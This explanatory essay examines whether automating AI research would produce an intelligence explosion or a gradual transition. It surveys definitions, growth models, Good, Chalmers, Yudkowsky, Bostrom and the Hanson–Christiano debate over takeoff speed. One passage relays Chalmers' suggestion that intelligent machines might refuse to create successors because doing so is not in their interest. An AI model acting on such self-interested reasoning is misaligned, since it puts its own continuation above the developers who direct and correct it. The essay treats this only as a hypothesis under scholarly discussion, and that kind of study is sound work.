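# Would automation lead to an intelligence explosion, or would the transition to advanced AI be gradual?

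## What is in dispute and the terms it uses

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems, by doing the research that improves them, make years of progress in months or less. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965, reasoning that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. Others expect the transition to advanced AI to take decades. They argue that good ideas become harder to find, computing power and other inputs stay scarce, and firms and public bodies need years to change how they work.

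A few companies have begun to hand AI R&D, the research and engineering that produces better AI systems, to the systems themselves, so a dispute that was long about hypothetical machines now concerns current practice. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite figures from the developer Anthropic showing that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. They conclude that an intelligence explosion is possible, though they call the evidence preliminary and partly mixed. Naam (2026) argued the sceptical side in the same month in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. According to a summary by the economics blogger Noah Smith in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Naam argues that AI automates only short stretches of research,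 that returns diminish, that further progress demands exponentially more computing power and money, and that the pace of progress had not yet picked up.

The answer matters for safety because the rate of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models increase, as the Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). It also matters for jobs. Workers and schools can adjust to a change spread over decades, but GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary of the paper by Chan and colleagues, warns of large-scale labour disruption that arrives faster than society can adapt. For government, the concern is that an explosion could turn a modest lead in AI into a decisive one, which would weaken the checks that states, companies and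 branches of government now exert on one another.

### Three separate questions

People in this debate often treat three separate claims as one: that AI will automate AI research, that this would accelerate AI progress, and that the rest of the economy would then change at the same speed. A person can accept any of these claims and doubt the next.

Automation means that a machine does work that a person did before, which can be a single task, a whole job or an entire process. A research engineer writes code, reads logs, hunts for bugs, decides which experiments get scarce computing time and discusses the results with colleagues. An AI system that takes over the coding has automated one task and left the engineer the others. It has automated the job once it does everything the engineer was paid to do. Full automation of AI development means that no step between the first idea for a new model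 and the finished model needs a person. Until then, the remaining human work can limit the speed of the whole process. If a project has ten steps of equal length, done one after another, and AI makes nine of them instantaneous, the project runs ten times faster, and any further speedup has to come from the tenth step.

Companies may also not use AI for work it can do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calls AI research "automatable" when AI can autonomously make improvements at least equivalent to those of human researchers at equal cost. Companies might still employ people to do this research because new methods spread slowly or because a regulator requires it.

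Observers disagree about what would follow from automation, even when they look at the same laboratories. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes two views. Some see the use of AI in research as the start of the loop that Good described. Others compare it to the move from machine code to modern programming languages, which made the work much easier but left people directing it. Even full automation would not settle the question. Good thought that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow from a machine that could design better machines, but Cunningham and colleagues reply that it may not if ideas become harder to find or a scarce input limits progress. A laboratory that works twice as fast as it did last year has sped up, but its progress accelerates in the sense at issue only if the faster work keeps making later work faster still. Cunningham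 and colleagues call this "self-sustaining acceleration" when it would continue even with the number of human researchers and the stock of computing power held fixed.

The economy could lag behind all of this. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that produce economic output, and show that the loop needs only the narrow ones. AI might therefore improve quickly at programming and parts of mathematics, where a computer can easily check an answer, while its value in other work grows at an ordinary rate. Chan and colleagues add a physical example. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, ship and inject a vaccine.

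Arguments for a rapid transition often chain these claims together. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most. He believes this will compress a great deal of progress into a single year, and that AI will equal the best human experts in every field by 2030. These are separate predictions, and even the last does not cover how soon hospitals, builders or courts would put such AI to work.

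### Recursive self-improvement, intelligence explosion, takeoff

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it may drive, and a singularity as the hypothesised end state. Writers agree more on this order than on what each term means.

In recursive self-improvement (RSI), AI systems help build better AI systems, which then contribute more to the next round. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) stresses that this loop can run through people, AI agents, automated tests and data centres together, so long as the gains from one round add to the capacity for the next. RSI therefore does not require a single program that rewrites its own code. A chess program that improves by playing against itself does not qualify, because getting better at chess does not make it better at improving. *From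 AGI to ASI* (2026) lists better code and designs, better data, and the division of labour among many AI agents as routes to RSI.

The disagreement is over how much of the work AI must do for the term to apply. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserved the term for an AI system capable of "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". A month earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had applied it to something far weaker, which Anthropic said it was already seeing: "AI contributing to speeding up the research and development of AI itself". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is more inclusive still, counting cases in which people do almost all of the work and cases in which the gains quickly fizzle out.

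Ball (2026), in *Iron Makes Iron*, proposes two terms in place of one. "Weak recursion" occurs when a technology is a key input into making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron tools to make iron, or railways carried the material for further railways. "Strong recursion" requires a technology that plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself, which has never happened as far as anyone knows. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, found in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), in a sentence Ball quotes, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice its earlier rate. AI's part in that speed-up counts as recursive self-improvement on Ord's definition but not on Anthropic's, since human researchers remain in control of the process, as The Indian Express'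 *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes. Ball, who works at OpenAI but writes in his own name, reads the finding as good evidence of weak recursion and sees almost none of the strong kind.

"Intelligence explosion" also has no settled definition. Chan and colleagues mean an acceleration "compressing advances that would otherwise take years into months or less". Cunningham and colleagues mean that "AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time", a much stronger condition that no physical process is likely to meet. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, describe AI that builds better AI "faster and better than the last time, resulting in exponential growth in AI capabilities". Taken strictly, this description is inconsistent, because growth in which every round is faster and larger than the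 one before is faster than exponential. Two people could therefore make the same forecast and still disagree about whether it includes an intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues' definition is more useful for most purposes because it describes something that could happen. The condition Cunningham and colleagues describe can be called a "finite-time singularity".

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people call it fast or slow according to its length. (Online discussions also use "FOOM" for a very fast one.) Its length depends on which milestones mark its start and end. For example, an AI that can do all AI research and an AI that can do every task at a computer could arrive years apart. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz remarks of such forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that "different people are talking about different things."

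### Three shapes of growth

Suppose some measure of AI ability takes 12 months to double for the first time. Its growth after that depends on how long each later doubling takes. The table gives the months per doubling for three cases.

| Doubling | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Finite-time singularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (to 2 times the start) | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2nd (4 times) | 12 | 10.9 | 6 |
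| 3rd (8 times) | 12 | 10.0 | 3 |
| 4th (16 times) | 12 | 9.2 | 1.5 |
| 5th (32 times) | 12 | 8.6 | 0.75 |
| Months for all five | 60 | 50.7 | 23.25 |
| Months for endlessly many | no limit | no limit | 24 |

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time. In the middle column the pace rises from 1 doubling a year to 1.1, then 1.2, and so on. Growth speeds up without end, but the quantity stays finite at every future date. In the last column each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The total time in months, 12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + …, never exceeds 24, so infinitely many doublings fit into two years. Ord traces this last pattern to a 1985 model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which AI researchers run on the chips they design. When the chips become twice as fast, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes half the time.

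The last two columns can be hard to tell apart. If each doubling takes a constant percentage less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time, so the growth is a singularity on paper even when the percentage is small. At 10%, the total is 120 months, but the first five doublings take 49 months, hardly different from the middle column. Ord concludes more generally that nobody can tell from a finite stretch of data which kind of growth is under way. Chan and colleagues model a case of the constant-percentage type. They assume that AI research is fully automated, that historical estimates of the returns to research continue to hold and that nothing else slows progress. Each doubling of software quality then takes about 76% as long as the last. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress is ten times faster after roughly a year and a half. Infinitely many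 doublings would fit into about 19 months, but Chan and colleagues say their model breaks down before then.

Hardly anyone expects a real quantity to become infinite. Ord objects that improvement comes in rounds, and each round takes time. If every round takes at least, say, a week, only finitely many fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. He considers a mixed path plausible, in which growth is exponential at the speed of human research, then faster than exponential while automation shortens the rounds, then exponential again at machine speed, and finally levels off.

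The shape of progress also depends on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating for players, but Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which their improvement has been exponential. Overall scores of AI ability have the same ambiguity, so a claim that progress is "exponential" means little unless the scale is known.

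Economists use elasticities to describe what makes growth fade, hold steady or accelerate. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same. If a laboratory with 1% more researchers makes 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity of discoveries with respect to researchers is 0.5. The elasticities along a feedback loop multiply, so a low elasticity at one step weakens the whole loop, and the combined strength of the loops determines the path of growth. A related term, the elasticity of substitution, describes how easily one input can replace another. A baker can easily swap one brand of flour for another, but more flour does not make up for a missing oven. When the elasticity of substitution is below 1, the scarce input limits the output however plentiful the others become. One of the main disputes is whether computing power for experiments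 limits AI research in this way.

### Fast and discontinuous are different things

A fast transition takes little time, while a discontinuous one contains a jump, a gain far larger than the earlier trend would suggest. A transition can be fast without a jump. In the last column of the table, every doubling follows from the one before by the same rule, yet the fifth takes about three weeks. A slow transition can also contain a jump. A single invention might deliver two years' worth of ordinary progress overnight, after which the old pace resumes and the transition could still last decades. An argument that AI will improve without sudden leaps therefore does not show that it will improve slowly.

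All AI progress happens in steps when viewed closely enough. Ord compares it to the howl of a microphone placed too near its speaker, where the volume rises in steps too short to hear. In AI research, a step can take seconds for an agent that revises the software around it, months for the training of a new model, or decades for a new generation of chip-making machines. How smooth the progress looks depends on how often an observer sees new systems. If a company's systems follow the last column and the public sees only two of them, one finished in month 18 and the other five months later, the company's engineers see three successive doublings while the public sees a single eightfold increase. The public also has no chance to learn from any harm the systems in between might have done.

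## The argument for an intelligence explosion, 1965 to 2014

### Good's argument and the premise that carries it

I. J. Good was a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, spent most of his pages on how the brain handles meaning and memory, because he thought that the designers of such a machine would need to understand human thought better. The explosion takes up only a few sentences, which amount to four steps:

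1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. The machine will therefore be able to design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines will be better designers still, and the improvement will go on until human intelligence is "left far behind".

Steps 2 and 3 are hard to dispute. If people built the first machine as well as they could, then that machine, being a better designer, could build one better than itself. Step 4 needs more than this, because the improvements may shrink. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10% better than itself, the second designs one that is 5% better, the third 2.5%, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine is better than its maker, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. If each generation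 instead gains the full 10%, the machines are over 100 times as capable as the first after 49 generations. The argument therefore depends on the premise that a better designer produces a proportionally better design. In the passage that made the idea famous, Good asserts this premise with the word "unquestionably" and gives no argument for it.

### Vinge and the pace of improvement

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) brought the idea to a wider audience. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, told a NASA-sponsored symposium that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from computers, large networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He also quoted a condition that later writers often leave out, that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

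Vinge's argument was mainly about speed. He thought that once minds smarter than ours drive progress, they will create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale". He compared this to the rise of human thought. Natural selection tests an adaptation by letting animals live or die, while people can try out an idea in their heads thousands of times faster, and machines would be faster still. This is a good reason to expect a faster search for improvements, but improvement itself may not speed up as much, because improvements may become rarer as the search goes on. Vinge also doubted that speed was enough, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

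He also described what would happen if he was wrong. Progress in computer hardware would level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing it. People would have very powerful machines, but there would be no intelligence explosion.

### Chalmers and the proportionality thesis

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the argument in steps so that opponents would have to say exactly which one they reject. He distinguished human-level AI from "AI+", which is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++", which is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argued that, barring what he called defeaters, human-level AI will arrive within centuries, AI+ within decades of that, and AI++ within decades of AI+. A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their ability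 to create others, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

He supported the first claim by noting that the brain appears to be a machine, which engineers could in principle copy, and that evolution produced it without foresight. The second claim depends on whether the method used to build the first human-level AI can be improved to produce greater intelligence. Sexual reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but people can't refine it to produce geniuses, and a more exact copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm and train for longer. Companies now build all the leading AI systems this way, which favours his second claim.

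The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's step 4, and Chalmers stated the premise it was missing. His proportionality thesis is that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If this is true, each system can create a successor that is better by at least a fixed ratio, and enough repetitions will reach any level of intelligence. The thesis only has to hold until the gains multiply to a level worth calling superintelligence, which Chalmers suggested might be, for example, 100 times the human level.

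The thesis depends on a scale for intelligence. Chalmers conceded that if the argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, perhaps a logarithmic one, so he restricted it to scales that match ordinary intuition. He also gave a version that needs no general notion of intelligence, only one ability that amplifies itself. Programming is an example, because better programmers can build systems that program even better. Whether other abilities also explode depends on whether they improve along with it. He thought skill at science might, but was less sure about wisdom. The same issue arises with Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad abilities.

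Chalmers listed several ways the argument could fail. Humans might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, or just short of the level needed to build something smarter. Gains might shrink from one generation to the next. Growth in the self-amplifying ability might not improve any other important ability. People or the machines might also choose to stop, which he thought was the most likely of these. He took shrinking gains most seriously among the obstacles that lie in intelligence itself, but replied that small differences in design ability can make very large differences in what gets designed. For example, Turing designed a computer, while an average person would have designed nothing of importance.

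This reply is weak because it compares the output of two people without any measure of how far apart their abilities were. Turing's computer was also not a better designer than Turing, so the example contains no second generation. His fallback argument is stronger, that even if gains in intelligence shrink, machines only somewhat cleverer than people but far faster would have much of the same effect.

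Two years later, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*. By his rough count, four wholeheartedly supported the idea and seven wholeheartedly opposed it. He called it "a mild disappointment" that none concentrated on the proportionality thesis, since he suspected that the argument depended largely on it. The AI researcher Drew McDermott came closest, objecting that a series of ever smaller gains reaches a limit, as in the halving example above. Chalmers answered that he had stipulated a minimum gain per generation, but accepted that one could doubt whether real systems would achieve it.

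He also passed on a parody from a teacher at one of his talks, which defines a superteacher as someone who surpasses every existing teacher at all teaching activities. Training teachers is one of these activities, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and there would "unquestionably" be a teaching explosion. The parody has the same form as Good's argument, but few people believe its conclusion. Proportionality fails, because a teacher who is 10% better does not produce pupils who teach 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain limits what any teacher can add. Someone who accepts the argument for machines has to explain why designing machines is different from training teachers.

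### Yudkowsky and the returns on reinvested thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, offered such an explanation in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He replaced the yes-or-no question with one of degree, asking what return an AI would get if it used its thinking to develop better algorithms or faster computers, and then used the additional thinking in the same way.

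Yudkowsky illustrated the question with the first nuclear reactor, a pile that Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Its behaviour depended on k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 0.5, 100 neutrons lead to 50, then 25, and the reaction dies out after about 200 in total. If k is above 1, the reaction grows until something stops it. In Fermi's pile k was 1.0006, and the neutrons doubled every two minutes. The doubling was this slow only because about 0.6% of neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If k had been 1.0006 for the immediate neutrons alone, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on the return per round, which Ord made central to his analysis in 2026. Yudkowsky added that uranium is not intelligent and that he meant the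 pile as a simple first case, not as an argument by analogy.

He then sketched three positions. In the first, k is well below 1, and millions of machine geniuses would achieve little more than one. Many problems in computer science require exponentially more computation for each further step of performance, so an amount of thinking w might return only log(w). Reinvesting that return hardly helps. With w at 1,000 units and natural logarithms, the first round yields 6.908, the second yields 6.915, and later rounds yield barely more.

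In the second position, k is slightly above 1. This appears to have been true of the world economy, where clever people have reinvested their discoveries for generations and growth has stayed roughly exponential. AI would then raise the growth rate gradually, because no single system could contribute much compared with everyone else. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson, his opponent in a longer debate about sudden jumps.

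The third position, with k far above 1, is the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky gave two arguments for it. The first is that evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so large gains in intelligence did not require exponentially more effort. He called this comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and elapsed time is a poor measure of effort because population sizes and the strength of selection also changed. The second, better argument is that people have never been able to use their discoveries to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, whereas an AI could do the equivalent. Machine design also differs in this way from the teaching parody, where the pupils' brains stay the same. Machines would therefore have a feedback loop that people lack, but the argument does not give the value of k. Yudkowsky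 treated the question as an open problem and proposed that each side write down its assumed returns precisely enough that historical evidence could refute them.

### Bostrom's formula

The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the same problem into one line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that people or the system itself put into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. Bostrom expected optimisation power to rise, first because a human-level machine would attract money and attention, and then because the machine would do more and more of the work. He used the term "crossover" for the point at which the machine contributes more than everyone else. He also expected recalcitrance to fall, and concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. According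 to *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading group's summary of the chapter, a fast takeoff would take minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries.

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, wrote the formula out as an equation. Let I be the system's intelligence. The effort is αI + β, where αI is the system's own contribution, which grows with its intelligence, and β is the constant contribution of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant k (unrelated to Yudkowsky's k), then

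dI/dt = (αI + β) / k

and the solution is exponential growth. Once the system's own contribution dominates, its intelligence doubles about every 0.69 × k/α units of time.

Recalcitrance may also rise with intelligence, because a system makes the easy improvements first. Benthall let it rise in a straight line, with constants of its own:

dI/dt = (αI + β) / (γI + δ)

As I becomes large, β and δ stop mattering and the speed approaches α/γ. Intelligence then grows by the same amount each year instead of exploding, because the effort a system puts into improving itself and the difficulty of the next improvement rise in the same proportion.

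The table shows these two cases and three others for a system that does all the work on itself and starts at level 1, improving by 10% a year.

| Recalcitrance | After 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls as 1/I | 2.00 | infinite | – | – | finite-time singularity |
| Constant | 1.65 | 2.72 | 7.39 | 148 | exponential |
| Rises as √I | 1.56 | 2.25 | 4.00 | 12.3 | quadratic |
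| Rises as I | 1.50 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 6.0 | linear |
| Rises as I² | 1.41 | 1.73 | 2.24 | 3.3 | slower than linear |

All five systems improve themselves, and each puts more effort into doing so as it becomes more intelligent. Yet after 50 years the slowest has reached only three times its starting level, while the fastest became infinite after 10 years. The existence of a feedback loop therefore does little to settle whether an explosion would follow. If an explosion means years of progress in months, exponential growth does not amount to one either. In the second row, the doubling time stays at about seven years. Benthall counts any exponential growth as an explosion, which is too broad.

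The formula is close to a definition. Bostrom gave no units for intelligence, effort or recalcitrance, as Benthall notes, so any path of growth will fit some assumption about recalcitrance. His conclusion depends on his reasons for expecting recalcitrance to be low. One reason was that a new human-level machine could quickly read everything on the internet. A commenter on *Superintelligence 6* objected that developers would already have used such an easy source of improvement on the way to human level. Companies now train language models on a large part of the public internet from the start, which supports this objection. Another objection in the same discussion was that this kind of gain comes only once. That left Bostrom's claim that effort would rise enormously, but the commenter found no estimate in the chapter of how large the rise would be or when the crossover would come.

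### Objections that deny the loop

Some critics deny that machines could improve themselves in the way an intelligence explosion requires. In a commentary on Chalmers' paper, the logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful computational class, so a chain of machines that starts with ordinary AI can never reach superintelligence. Chalmers replied that superintelligence does not require a more powerful class. If people are computers in Bringsjord's sense, a mouse and Einstein both belong to the ordinary class, and there is no reason to think Einstein is near the top of it.

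François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argued in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture as well as a brain. A human brain in the body of an octopus, he wrote, might not survive for long. Most of what people can do also comes from tools, books and institutions that earlier generations left them. On this view, a machine that redesigned only its own "brain" would soon be limited by its surroundings. Chalmers had already answered critics who stressed embodiment and culture. If these are essential to intelligence, he wrote, engineers can supply them by giving an AI a robotic body and a society of other intelligent systems. This answers the claim that machines cannot have such intelligence, but not Chollet's point about speed, because a society of machines that has to run experiments in the physical world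 improves no faster than the experiments allow.

Salvaggio (2026) instead asked what the "self" in self-improvement is. Strictly speaking, no machine in Good's argument improves itself, because each designs another. In an AI company, the whole arrangement of people, models and data centres improves from round to round. In Benthall's version of the formula, drawing the boundary of the "system" more widely moves effort from β to αI but doesn't change the rate of progress at that moment. Doubts about the self therefore don't count against a feedback loop that runs through a company. They matter more for the machines' motives. Chalmers allowed that intelligent machines might refuse to create successors because it would not be in their interest, and a machine that did not regard its successor as itself would have one reason to refuse.

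### Objections that deny its strength

In his other argument, Chollet accepts that the loop exists. Science already improves itself, because discoveries lead to better instruments, computers and methods, which lead to further discoveries. The number of scientists and their resources have grown exponentially, but he judges that scientific progress has been roughly linear. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance has risen about as fast as effort.

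There is no agreed scale for scientific progress, so the straight line in Chollet's example may come from the choice of scale. Yudkowsky's point about fixed brains also applies, since the scientists in that example could not improve their own brains. But even a machine that can improve its own mind faces problems that become harder. Its progress accelerates only if each advance adds more to its research effort than to the difficulty of the next advance. Chollet's evidence is a reason to doubt that this happens, and economists have since tried to measure both effects directly.

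Benthall tried to show, without appealing to history, that the loop is weak. He considered a machine that predicts the world by Bayes' rule, which combines prior beliefs with data. The machine can make its calculations more accurate until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It cannot intelligently improve its prior beliefs, since by definition they contain whatever it did not learn from data. Any further improvement requires more data or better hardware, both of which it has to get from outside. He concluded that a machine that only rewrites its own software will not cause an intelligence explosion.

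Ceilings of this kind show that improvement must end, but not how soon, and Chalmers saw little reason to think that human thought is near them. The claim about prior beliefs also fits AI research poorly, because researchers routinely change the design of a learning system, which affects what it learns easily, and keep the versions that perform better in tests. Benthall calls his own argument less than decisive. Its lasting point is that the strength of the loop depends on the supply of chips and data as well as on cleverness.

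In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2022) disputes the claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He argues that this claim rests on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom argues for it well enough to overcome the reasons for doubt. A central reason is diminishing returns.

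The full claim requires proportionality to hold almost exactly over dozens of generations. If the 10% gain per generation in the first example instead shrinks by a twentieth each time, from 10% to 9.5% to about 9%, the total never exceeds about seven times the starting level. If it shrinks by a fiftieth each time, the limit is about 130 times the starting level. Chalmers thought the gains might even grow, because a 10% increase in ability could lead to breakthroughs, but his evidence was the comparison with Turing.

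Thorstad's objection is therefore strong against the claim that compounding alone would produce superintelligence. It has less force against the weaker claim that Chan and colleagues make. A research process that ran ten times faster for six months would make as much progress as five years at the old pace, even if it then slowed down for the reasons Thorstad gives.

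## The debate since 2008 on a sudden jump or continuous growth

In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts about how abruptly self-improvement would start and whether one group could get far ahead of everyone else. They later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). By Hanson's summary, both thought that machine intelligence would probably appear within a century and have an almost unprecedented impact. They differed most on the chance that a single AI program would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1%, and he took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

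### A few deep insights or thousands of small ones

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which improves its tools, uses the better tools to improve them again, and keeps the results to itself until it can take over most industries. He wrote that Douglas Engelbart had come closest to trying this. Engelbart proposed in 1962 that people use computers to build better computer tools, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He had many of the key ideas long before others, yet he lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Hanson's explanation was that a useful tool takes thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and the small ones accumulate across a large community of builders and users. Competitors also copy what works, so a lead rarely lasts.

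Yudkowsky thought Engelbart's loop was too weak because better tools didn't improve the brains that used them, a limit he stressed again in 2013. He saw a similar limit in natural selection, which produced butterflies and cats but rarely changed as a process, as it did when sexual reproduction began. He argued that an AI able to redesign itself would make no real progress below some level of ability, but above that level each improvement would help with the next. The first project to cross it could be far ahead before its rivals had anything to copy.

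His favourite evidence was the step from chimpanzees to humans, where a modest change in the brain led to language, mathematics and control of the planet. Hanson replied in a comment, *How is this not a surface analogy?*, that chimpanzees could not copy the human innovation because genes do not cross between species. Among humans, ideas spread by imitation and conversation, which has limited how much the first people to have them could gain. This reply is good if AI developers learn from one another's products and hire one another's staff, but weaker if an AI makes the decisive improvement inside a single company and nobody outside can inspect it.

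Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson foresaw the kind of AI that companies later built. Yudkowsky expected programmers to write AI by hand, and Hanson expected computer copies of scanned human brains to come first. A commenter on *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, argued that developers mostly train new systems from scratch without reusing parts of old ones, which fits Yudkowsky's view better. The commenter credited Hanson because the systems depend heavily on imitating human experts.

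### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson also relied on economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years and found three long periods of steady exponential growth with accelerations between them. In the fit he preferred, output doubled every 224,000 years under foraging and every 909 years under farming. The industrial mode in that fit has a doubling time of 6.3 years, but it had not yet fully taken over. A simpler fit gives industry a doubling time of 15 years. In *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008), written for IEEE Spectrum, he used rounded doubling times of 250,000, 900 and 15 years for the three modes.

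The switch to farming made growth about 250 times as fast, and the switch to industry about 60 times. Hanson wrote that another switch of that size would make the world economy double every week to every month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 gives about three weeks and three months. His shorter range roughly matches the result of using the 6.3-year figure.) He expected a much larger acceleration than the Industrial Revolution, but one spread across the whole economy, with no single project controlling it.

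Yudkowsky objected to extrapolating a trend past a change in its cause. Human engineers had set the pace of improvement in computer chips, and he saw no reason for that pace to hold once minds a million times faster were designing them. Hanson himself put the probability that his series would not continue at between a quarter and a half. In comments on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, one researcher who had modelled long-run growth judged the data so bad that sophisticated statistics might add little to verbal argument.

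The same history can also look like one long acceleration. In *Hyperbolic growth*, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, listed how long each doubling of world output since the year 0 took: 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20, 15, 20 and more than 20. Growth accelerated over several centuries without an obvious jump, then stopped accelerating in the second half of the twentieth century. Hanson had tested a single accelerating curve and found that it fitted much worse than his separate modes, with an average error of 10% against less than 2%. The curve also predicted infinite output in 2004. But his three modes include only two switches, which are little evidence for forecasting a third.

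### Christiano's "slow" takeoff

In 2018 Christiano stated the gradual view as a testable prediction. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he predicts that world output will double over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. He also expects an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. His main reason is that anyone who can build an impressive machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and it would already have been valuable. Weaker AI would therefore have changed the world a great deal before transformative AI arrived.

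If output grows steadily and doubles in n years, its annual growth rate is 2^(1/n) − 1. The table gives this rate for the doubling times in the debate.

| Doubling time | Growth per year | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| 900 years | 0.08% | Hanson's farming mode |
| 25 years | 2.8% | World economy when the 2021 exchange took place |
| 15 years | 4.7% | Hanson's industrial mode |
| 8 years | 9.1% | An early stage of Christiano's takeoff |
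| 4 years | 18.9% | The doubling that makes a takeoff "slow" |
| 1 year | 100% | The doubling that has to come later |
| 1 month | 409,500% | The slow end of Hanson's next mode |

A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, almost seven times the present rate. If a one-year doubling followed immediately, the world economy would quadruple in five years, instead of the fifty it would take at today's rate. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, lists Christiano's test beside Bostrom's categories, under which five years would count as a moderate takeoff. Christiano called his version slow only in comparison with the hours or weeks that some of his opponents had in mind, and he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

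Christiano's test can mislead because it measures the economy, which can jump even when AI advances smoothly. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* describes an economy in two parts, one driven by AI and one not. Suppose that AI produces 0.1% of world output and that this part grows tenfold every year, while everything else grows by 3%. Although both rates are constant, total output grows by 4% in the first year, 12% in the second, 80% in the third and over 400% in the fourth. When the first one-year doubling begins, output has risen by only about a quarter over the previous four years, so the takeoff counts as fast. If the AI part only tripled each year, the takeoff would count as slow. The result depends on how fast AI's share of output grows while it is still too small to notice.

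### How often technologies have jumped

Christiano's point about slightly worse versions is partly a claim about history. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last updated in 2020) looked for inventions that might have caused a jump, picked measures of performance for each, and collected 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. It expressed every jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if a quantity stands at 600 and has been rising by two units a year, and five years later an invention takes it to 800, that is 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The investigation counted jumps of more than 10 years as substantial and those of more than 100 as large, and it called a jump robust if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to stand out from it.

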